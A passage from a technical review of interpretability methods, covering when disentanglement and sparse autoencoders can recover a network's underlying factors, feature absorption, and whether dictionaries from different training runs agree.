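Under this assumption, an older algorithm called Hessian eigenmaps can recover a linear mixture of the factors, given unlimited data. It finds each picture's nearest neighbours, uses PCA to get flat coordinates for each neighbourhood, and joins these into one coordinate system for the whole dataset. ICA can then separate the factors if they are independent and sufficiently far from normal. The guarantee still holds if only a rescaled version of the factors satisfies local isometry, so it doesn't matter whether one measures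 the square's position in centimetres or by its logarithm.

Horan and colleagues tested the combined method on eight sets of realistic pictures from an image generator, including cats that varied in pose and fur colour. It found both factors in every set. For one set of cats, the features had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the ordinary autoencoders. The method took seconds, while training an autoencoder took over an hour. But the researchers sampled the factors independently and uniformly, so half of the assumptions held by design. They also used 3,000 pictures for only two factors, or about 55 values per factor. The same density for six factors would require 27 billion pictures.

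Simon and colleagues drop the assumptions of equal strength and independence. Besides perpendicular effects, their theorem for dependent factors requires a dataset in which every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. In the earlier example of a ball on a rectangular field, this condition favours the two coordinates along the sides, because a ball can be as far from the centre as the corners only at certain angles. For a javelin that has to land in a fan-shaped sector, the condition would favour distance and angle. The choice depends on the shape of the area, which seems reasonable here but need not match how people describe positions.

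The proof also requires, roughly, that any interaction between factors already shows up when they vary one at a time. This condition applies to pairs of models, so it excludes some alternative models by assumption. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats perpendicular effects as one of a larger family of restrictions on the generator. These restrictions also allow a wide range of factor distributions.

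In 720 training runs on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, Simon and colleagues found that ordinary models fitted the data without recovering the factors. Penalizing effects that weren't perpendicular often led to almost perfect recovery, and dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones.

Another of their experiments may explain why some of the 12,600 autoencoders in the earlier study were well disentangled. A standard variational autoencoder represents the uncertainty in each latent variable separately, which earlier work had shown to favour perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues replaced this representation with a more flexible one but kept the pressure towards independence. On Shapes3D, the average mutual information gap fell from 0.228 to 0.062. Much of the success that researchers had credited to independence therefore seems to depend on a preference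 for separate effects.

### Checking the assumptions without labels

Researchers can check some of these conditions on the features a method returns, such as whether two principal components have nearly equal variances, whether the outputs of ICA are independent, and whether gradients overlap. Horan and colleagues also compute a score for local isometry, which is the correlation between distances in the pictures and distances in the features for nearby pairs. For the cats, the score was 0.68 for their method and 0.12 for the autoencoder. They used this score to choose the size of the neighbourhoods, so it can replace labels for at least one decision.

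A failed check suggests that the model is wrong or that the algorithm hasn't found the best solution, but a successful check is weaker evidence. Horan and colleagues point out that some description of the data always approximately satisfies local isometry, whether or not it corresponds to the factors anyone wants. Similarly, if ICA returns independent features, an independent description exists, but two of the factors the experimenter varied may still have been correlated. The assumption that the network is lazy is particularly hard to check, because one would need to know which changes to a picture the factors can produce. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when none of the allowed models is correct, which is presumably the normal situation with real activations.

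Correlation between concepts is the most obvious violation of the independence assumption. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most of its training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns were dark. An explanation should reveal this mistake by separating darkness from the lantern. But the two are strongly correlated in the training data, so a method that relies on independence is least trustworthy in cases like this, where someone would want to use it.

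Separate effects can fail even for very simple concepts. Suppose that the spot of light is brightest in the middle and fades outwards along a bell curve. Making it larger and making it brighter both add light to many of the same pixels, and the angle between the two effects is 45 degrees. Effects do become perpendicular if we describe the spot by its size and by the product of size and brightness. A search for perpendicular effects would therefore reject the description that most people would give and could return the other one. (A spot with a sharp edge comes closer to satisfying the assumption, because a small change in size then affects only its rim.)

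Whether two effects are perpendicular also depends on how the camera records them. If one factor changes two pixels by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1), the inner product is 0. If the camera doubles the first pixel's values, the effects become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the inner product is 3. Disjoint effects remain disjoint after this rescaling, but they are rarer. A change in lighting, for example, can affect every pixel, so it will overlap with the effects of almost any other factor. Text has no obvious equivalent of a separate region of pixels for a concept such as sarcasm.

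Even the requirement that every combination be possible excludes many ordinary concepts. A picture can't show a poodle without showing a dog, so "poodle" and "dog" can't both be factors as Simon and colleagues define them, no matter how many photographs we collect.

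## Sparsity as a substitute for labels

Another assumption that could take the place of labels is sparsity, which means that each activation combines only a few of the many factors a network can represent. A text about tennis, for example, rarely mentions poodles, mortgages or photosynthesis. Sparse autoencoders depend on this assumption. Unlike independence, it allows factors to be correlated. It also makes it possible in principle to recover more factors than a layer has numbers, whereas ICA and the other methods for undoing a linear mixture find at most one factor per number.

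### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder starts from an activation x, a list of N numbers. Its encoder subtracts a fixed list b and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which gives a raw score for each of m features, where m is usually several times N. A sparsifying step then sets most of the scores to zero. In the common TopK design, it keeps only the k largest. Finally, the autoencoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction in the dictionary D and adds up the results:

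z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts W, D and b to minimize the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. In their paper on sparse autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues rebuilt activations of 768 numbers from a dictionary of 4,096 directions, using 40 at a time.

An older design uses ReLU as its sparsifying step, so it keeps every positive score. Training also penalises the total size of the scores, λ(z₁ + … + z_m), to limit how many features it uses. A larger λ gives sparser scores and usually a worse reconstruction.

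Finding the best k directions for an activation is a hard search problem even when the dictionary is known, and the encoder only approximates the answer with a single multiplication. This approximation can add a lot of error. Nelson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial activations generated from a dictionary of random directions, and it reached a mean squared error of 0.318. When they refined the encoder's scores over five steps, the error fell to 0.001.

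### Why rarely active factors stand out

Suppose a layer has two numbers, and its activation is (1, 0) for a text about tennis and (0, 1) for a text about cooking. Each topic occurs in 5% of texts, independently of the other. With one direction per topic, 100 texts have 10 nonzero scores on average. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which rebuild every activation just as well. But a text about tennis alone now has scores of 0.71 and 0.71, and one about cooking alone has 0.71 and −0.71. The average rises to about 19 nonzero scores per 100 texts, and the total size of the scores, ignoring signs, rises from 10 to about 14.

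The rotation in the impossibility proof is undetectable because two normally distributed factors form a round cloud of points, which looks the same when rotated. Two rarely active factors form a rough cross, with nearly all the points at the centre or on one of the arms, so a rotation can be detected.

The topics don't have to be independent. If their strengths vary separately from text to text, we need two scores for a text about both, whichever pair of directions we use. The correct pair therefore uses the fewest scores overall, as long as each topic sometimes occurs alone.

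But if the two topics always occur together, every text that mentions them needs two scores under any pair of directions, so sparsity doesn't favor any one pair. If their strengths also rise and fall together, the single direction (1, 1)/√2 can represent both, and sparsity then favors merging the topics.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

When a dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions, many alternatives besides rotations could fit the data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which any sparse method that reconstructs the data must recover the original dictionary and scores, up to harmless changes. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) showed that if the sparse scores are random, a number of examples proportional to n log n is enough to recover the dictionary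 from n-dimensional data.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend uniqueness to rivals with a different size or sparsity. They assume that the activation for every possible input x is

f(x) = A z(x)

where A contains M directions of length 1, and z(x) lists the strengths of M factors, none of them negative and at most K of them above zero. A rival dictionary B has m directions and uses at most k per input. The theorem has three conditions:

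- **Lower restricted isometry.** For some fixed γ > 0, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. If two different lists of K strengths produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and A would turn it into zero, which this condition forbids. The rival must satisfy the same condition with k in place of K.
- **Richness.** Every set of K factors occurs together in some possible inputs, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional spaces contains them all.
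- **Efficiency.** The rival uses fewer directions per input than the original (k < K), or it matches the original in both respects (m = M and k = K), or it is smaller and uses less than twice as many per input (m < M and k < 2K).

Under these conditions, only the original dictionary reproduces every activation exactly, apart from the order of its directions. A smaller exact dictionary must therefore use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

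The case K = 2 shows why a rival set of directions with the same size and sparsity has to match. Texts about tennis and London, in varying proportions, fill part of a plane. The rival set has to cover this region with pairs of its own directions. A pair that spans a different plane covers at most a line of the region, and a finite number of lines can't cover it, so one pair must span the same plane. The same argument applies to texts about tennis and injuries. The two planes meet only along the direction for tennis, so the rival set must contain that direction.

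All this assumes that such factors exist, and Peng and colleagues point out that one could take the strength of the conclusion as evidence against that assumption. Richness is also a strong assumption, and poodles and dogs again violate it. The theorem does not cover rivals that are at least as large as the original and use more directions per input, which matters because nobody knows M or K for a real network.

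Sparsity may also help separate the factors that class labels leave linearly mixed in a classifier's last layer. According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), if at most k factors are active at once and any 2k factor directions are linearly independent, the part of the layer that affects the output can determine all the factors, even if there are more factors than dimensions.

### The most common factors first

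Real autoencoders probably have too few directions for all the factors, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which factor i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all factors outside the m most common. A dictionary of m directions then contains a close match for every factor with

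pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

provided that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The number C depends on how close a match we want, but not on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers more and more of the common factors.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If the share of the i-th most common factor falls in proportion to 1/i², the number of factors covered grows like the square root of m, so a dictionary a hundred times as large covers only ten times as many. In simulations, the researchers recovered a much larger proportion of the factors than the guarantee implies. Their comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes also broadly support the principle.

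The theorem requires the dictionary to use the right number of directions per input. The strengths must vary over their whole range, and for any two factors, each must sometimes be active without the other. Peng and colleagues illustrate this last requirement with a person who describes the view from a window in as few words as possible. If the view always shows a tree beside a sidewalk, the invented word "sidewalktree" saves a word. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would have to say both "sidewalktree" and a second invented word, "nosidewalk".

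The invented words could still give shorter descriptions on average. If 80% of views show both things and 20% show only a tree, the invented words average 1.2 per view, compared with 1.8 for "tree" and "sidewalk". The only view they can't describe is a sidewalk without a tree, because no positive amounts of "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" add up to a sidewalk alone. So the theorem needs each thing to appear alone, and not too rarely. Autoencoders do learn such compound features in practice, a problem *Tree SAE* (2026) calls feature composition.

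### Same dictionary, different active features

Even with a fixed dictionary, it may be unclear which features are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders that reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features. The simplest case of their construction has four directions in a plane, with two active at a time:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, 0.89)

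The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, and also 0.75 times the sum of the third and fourth. If the four features had names, the two encoders' explanations of this input would use entirely different terms.

The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. The directions in the proof all lie in a k-dimensional space, so they would make a very poor dictionary for real activations. The result does not contradict Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, because four directions in a plane violate that theorem's first condition.

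To rule out such cases, researchers in signal processing use the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse list of scores z. If δ is 0, directions that can be active together are perpendicular. As δ approaches 1, some combinations of them may almost cancel out. In the plane, the scores (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75) cancel completely, so no δ below 1 will do.

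The restricted isometry property is very hard to verify. A dictionary of 4,096 directions has about 10⁹⁶ sets of 40, too many to check one by one. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves that computing the smallest valid δ is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every dictionary unless P = NP.

Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for combinations that come up in the data. They take the features active for one input together with those active for another, and require a δ below 1 for the combined set. Their Theorem 3.6 says that if two autoencoders trained on the same data satisfy this and have a small enough error on every input, their dictionaries and scores nearly match, apart from order and sign. The differences shrink to zero as the error does. The theorem also needs enough variety in which features occur together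 and in how strong they are. (When the researchers checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking language, they found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak and replaced it.)

However, the theorem applies only if the error is extremely small. Even if δ is 0, the proof allows an error of at most ζ/(24√k), where ζ measures the variety of the strengths and can't be much above 1 for activations of length 1. With k = 40, that limit is about 0.7% of the activation's length. On the language model Pythia-160M, the mean squared errors were between 0.15 and 0.18, which correspond to errors of roughly 40% of the length. So the theorem is a reason to want well-separated directions, but it doesn't guarantee anything about these autoencoders.

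### When one concept includes another

Suppose that sidewalks never appear without trees, although trees often appear alone. The words "tree" and "sidewalktree" then describe every view with a single word, whereas "tree" and "sidewalk" take two when there is a sidewalk. But these shorter descriptions use "tree" only for trees without a sidewalk.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports the same effect in sparse autoencoders and calls it feature absorption. It affects a parent concept that is present whenever a more specific child concept is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An autoencoder can add the direction for "starts with S" to the direction for "short" and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive whenever the word is "short".

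The proof that this pays is brief. Let the parent and child have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, each with strength 1 when present, and let a be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The child's feature has the direction f₂ + a f₁ and a score of 1. When the child is present, the parent's feature has a score of only 1 − a. The reconstruction is still perfect:

(1 − a) f₁ + (f₂ + a f₁) = f₁ + f₂

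But the scores add up to 2 − a instead of 2. If the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, full absorption reduces the average penalty from 0.30λ to 0.25λ. The proof lets the child's direction become longer than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 raises its score to 1.41, which is still less than 2.

The sparsity objective therefore rewards a dictionary that departs from the human hierarchy, even if all the factors are sparse and correspond to directions. Better training won't help, because absorption lowers the quantity that training minimises. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four factors. The autoencoder recovered all of them when they were independent, but when one factor (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), it absorbed the parent. Even when the hierarchy was imperfect, with the child occurring with the parent 95% of the time, the parent's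 score fell to 0.67 in inputs with both.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". Another feature, for variants of the word "short", had a small component along the "starts with S" direction. Removing this component removed the feature's effect on how the model identified the first letter. They tested hundreds of autoencoders and found absorption in every one, more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. However, they needed a probe trained on labelled first letters to find the words that features missed. Someone without those labels would reasonably name the first feature "starts with S".

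*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that absorption also damages the hierarchies that autoencoders learn from images. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links absorption to partial minima, solutions where training can get stuck.

Conversely, the parent can replace its children. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when one direction for "fruit" gives a lower loss than separate directions for apples, bananas and pears. If j kinds of fruit are present and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, the threshold is λ = α²j/(j − 1). Above it, the penalty avoided on j − 1 scores exceeds the total added error, which is α² for each of the j kinds.

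Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about parent concepts such as "pet". Suppose an autoencoder has to represent pets, dogs and cats. With room for one feature, it learns roughly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can represent all three concepts separately. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in dictionaries for a text-embedding model, which turns whole texts into lists of numbers. The table shows how often the feature that best matched "starts with a" was active for words beginning with different pairs of letters.

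| Directions in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per input as the largest one. Too strict a limit on active features may therefore be the main cause, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser autoencoders show more feature absorption.

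Peng and colleagues also prove that a large enough dictionary will have features that are active for almost the same inputs as the common parents and their children. The two proofs differ in what they assume about strengths. Chanin and colleagues give parent and child the same strength, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger, in which case the subtraction would produce a negative score, which their model doesn't include. Real networks could resemble either case, and perhaps both occur in one network for different concepts. Even in Peng and colleagues' more optimistic case, the directions aren't unique, because one can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and raise the parent's score to compensate.

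### What each design assumes about geometry

Autoencoders with different sparsifying steps also favour different kinds of concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the assumptions built into each design from the region of activation space where a feature can be active. These designs include JumpReLU, a version of ReLU that also removes small positive scores, and SpaDE, which the paper introduces.

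| Design | Where a feature is active | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Where its score is among the k largest | Concepts differ in direction, and all need equally many features |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Distance separates the concepts |

They tested these assumptions on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. In two dimensions, some clusters lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the others. They used the F1 score to measure how well a single feature matched a cluster, with 1 meaning that the feature was active on every point in the cluster and no others. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

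In another test, the clusters had from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could use more features for more complicated clusters.

SpaDE's features also best matched the object classes in a set of real photographs. But Hindupur and colleagues looked mainly at mutually exclusive concepts, such as these classes, which suit a method based on distance. SpaDE's advantage may not carry over to concepts that can occur in the same picture, such as stripes and indoor scenes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) traces the difference to whether a method treats concepts as directions or as points.

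Hindupur and colleagues compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' argument that a method's inductive bias must match the structure of the data. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A ReLU autoencoder has to cut that circle into pieces with flat boundaries, and its reconstruction error doesn't measure whether a person would have cut it in the same places.

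### Checking the conditions on a real network

Researchers can easily measure reconstruction error. They can also count how often learned features occur together or alone, and estimate how well separated the feature directions are. Nelson and colleagues take the 2k features with the highest raw scores for an input, add up the squared cosines between each direction and the others in that set, and average the totals. The result is 0 for perpendicular directions and about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. A standard TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and adding a penalty on this score during training reduced it to 0.11, close to the random level. But the score is an average, while the theorem depends on the worst combination, and the score covers only the kind of data the researchers measured.

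It is harder to tell whether k is right. Too small a k tends to produce directions that overlap, because several child features each contain some of the parent's direction. In Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, the median cosine between the directions for different prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the number of directions rose from 32,768 to 131,072 and k doubled. Overlap, which can be measured without labels, is therefore a useful warning sign, although the network itself might store related concepts in overlapping directions.

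These measurements cannot show that the activations are sums of a few factors, or that those factors ever occur separately. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together in the data, and their strengths rose and fell together, the dictionary could have a single direction for both and still pass every check.

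## Whether repeated extractions agree

If the data and training objective determined a sparse autoencoder's features, two runs that differed only in their random seeds would produce the same dictionary. Several groups have tested this, and their results look contradictory at first. One found that fewer than half of the features reappeared in a second run, while another reported an average similarity of 0.80 between runs.

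### How to compare two dictionaries

An autoencoder stores its features in an arbitrary order, so feature 12 in one run has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers first have to pair them up. They usually measure how alike two directions are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If the dictionaries contain directions a₁, …, a_m and b₁, …, b_m of length 1, the average similarity is

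(1/m) × max over pairings π of Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

Many researchers count a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner in the other extraction is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Directions in a high-dimensional space are rarely this close by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

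Two autoencoders with similar dictionaries can still activate different features for the same input, so Nelson and colleagues also compare which features are active. After pairing the features, they divide the number active in both runs by the number active in at least one. If each run activates 40 features and 20 of these match across runs, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33.

### Different seeds and sizes

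Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if matching by dictionary direction and matching by encoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,072 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

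They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. With two runs, 58% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in the other. With nine runs, about 35% still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share was falling slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict quite well which texts would activate it. The feature it was paired with in the second run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Someone who studied only the second run would have missed the first feature. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

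Changing the size of the dictionary causes a different kind of disagreement. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They took a feature from a larger dictionary, added it to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the feature duplicated much of the information already in the smaller dictionary.

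Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to help. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

Leask and colleagues also argue that features in large dictionaries are often compounds, like "sidewalktree". If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination.

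To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein combined features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of these parts, it picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they lost much of what distinguished the original features.

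### Common features are more stable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They trained several designs of autoencoder on Pythia-160M with 16,384 features each, and the TopK design reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. For each design they tried a range of settings and reported the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is an achievable result rather than what a typical user would get. Similarity also differs greatly between rare and common features, which the average doesn't show.

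| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions had similar meanings. A language model described both features in a pair, and another rated the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and those below 0.12 scored 1.7.

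Peng and colleagues' recovery principle predicts that common factors should appear in every sufficiently large dictionary, so they tested whether features were stable across dictionary sizes and training data. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one text-embedding model and 69.4% for a second had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Matching features by when they were active instead of by direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

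They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. One collection contained the other four, so some pairs shared texts. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, for principal component analysis. The shared texts therefore can't by themselves explain why the sparse dictionaries agreed.

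### How both sets of results can be true

The studies measured different things. Seventy percent of a 4,096-feature dictionary is about 2,900 features. If all of these reappear in a dictionary of 131,072, they make up only 2% of it, and the other 98% could still change with every seed. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, as one would expect if larger dictionaries add mostly rare features.

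The two studies also differed in the number of features active per input. Leask and colleagues' dictionaries all used between 35 and 44, whatever their size, while Peng and colleagues increased the number from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. Training strongly favors compounds like "blue square" when a large dictionary has few active features. This difference in active features probably explains some of the difference in results, although the studies also used different models.

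Leask et al. and Peng et al. disagree about which features are compounds. Leask et al. break features from a large dictionary, such as "Einstein", into broader ones, and so treat the features of a smaller dictionary as basic. Peng et al. treat the features of a large dictionary as basic and break features from a small dictionary into these narrower ones. For example, one of their small dictionaries had a feature for "transform" that also responded to the Transformers films and to electrical transformers, and their largest dictionary had separate features for these. If each set of directions can be written approximately as sums of the other, the sums don't show which set is more basic. Deciding that requires another criterion, such as how few features each description uses.

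In the most detailed study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different random seeds on the same layer of GPT-2. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run had a match in about 75% of the other 95 runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

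The stable features contributed more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often, and removing the unstable ones still did far less damage than removing the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

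Although individual unstable features rarely came back, together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose one run describes a four-dimensional region with the directions

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

and another run uses

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½).

Both sets span the whole region, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so a matching threshold of 0.7 would count all eight as unmatched. When the underlying factors usually occur together, sparsity favours neither set, and the random seed can determine which one is extracted.

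Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 80 directions spread over 32 dimensions and 20 confined to a single plane. Different runs found the first 80 almost every time, but a feature found in the plane in one run had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real network. Where it does explain the instability, a researcher could trust the region but should be wary of the names given to single features in it. That would be a problem for anyone looking for a rare but important concept, since rare features are the least stable.

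### Attempts to make runs agree

The studies disagree about which design is more stable, so it is unclear which one to choose to make extractions more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the older ReLU design, partly because many features in their ReLU autoencoder were hardly ever active. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiment, only 0.3% of the ReLU features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK at a similar number of active features. But the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for TopK.

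Runs can also be combined. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. The method requires training several autoencoders to get one, and it favours features that were already easy to find.

A standard TopK autoencoder allows only positive scores, so it needs separate directions for a concept and its opposite. Nelson and colleagues used a version that also allows negative scores and keeps the 40 largest regardless of sign. On Pythia-160M, this raised the overlap of active features between runs from 0.398 to 0.631, which means that roughly 31 of the 40 active features were shared, up from 23. The average similarity of the directions rose less, from 0.813 to 0.873.

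The other changes their theory recommends were less successful on this model. Adding a penalty for overlapping directions brought the overlap of active features back down to 0.526. Adding a more powerful encoder as well gave the best reconstruction but an overlap of 0.375, below the starting point. On the image model DINOv2, the version with the penalty did best, at 0.585 compared with 0.519 for standard TopK.

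Nelson and colleagues also tested how well the features could detect concepts chosen in advance. Accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four designs, so the large gain in stability made no difference. This can happen because the test uses labelled examples to pick out the most useful features, and each dictionary needs only a few good ones to do well, even if most of the others change from run to run.

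Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that errors in the encoder's one-step approximation push the dictionary in different directions in different runs. Their method replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse scores for each input, and then updates the dictionary. Because a sparsity penalty makes scores too small, the method recalculates the sizes of the nonzero scores without the penalty. It also discourages features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

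Choi and colleagues compared the method with six kinds of autoencoder on two image models and two language models. Averaged over all settings, the directions had a similarity of 0.84 between runs, and the scores of matched features had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of the six alternatives, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best alternative on each measure, so the main benefit is in the scores. The method is slower to train, and they tried it only on fairly small models.

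One of their experiments also shows that a method can improve its stability score by finding the same easy feature many times. Removing the rule against similar directions raised the average similarity on the image model CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then near-copies of others.

### What agreement is evidence of

Choi and colleagues also generated artificial data from known dictionaries, with four dictionary sizes and four degrees of imbalance between common and rare features. Runs that agreed with each other also tended to recover the true directions and scores, with correlations between agreement and recovery of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for scores. But these data were constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, and nobody knows how closely real activations fit that description.

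Even with artificial data, dictionaries can recover the true directions well but agree less well with each other. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on data with only 80 true directions. The best-matching features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because the spare features varied. So when whole dictionaries agree poorly, the true factors may still be present among many others, and one then needs some way to tell which they are.

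Agreement can also come from a shared mistake, as in the lamp example. Feature absorption lowers the training objective in every run, so separate runs may well agree on a "starts with S" feature that ignores the word "short". Two runs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that this was true of every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. They suspect that the shared seed helped other researchers match features between neighbouring layers.

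Comparing runs can still expose spurious features that pass other tests. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The scores were often about as good as those for trained models, especially among the larger models.

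An autoencoder can find features that are easy to describe even in a random network, which has learned nothing, because the input text has structure. If an input is a sparse sum x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum with the same z and new directions. The features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks were mostly simple, responding to one or a few particular tokens. They didn't become more abstract in later layers, whereas features from trained networks did. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticising the score, not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones.

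Stability distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the descriptions could still score highly. The stable features of the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something it learned, not only on the text and the autoencoder, though they need not correspond to separate steps in its computation.

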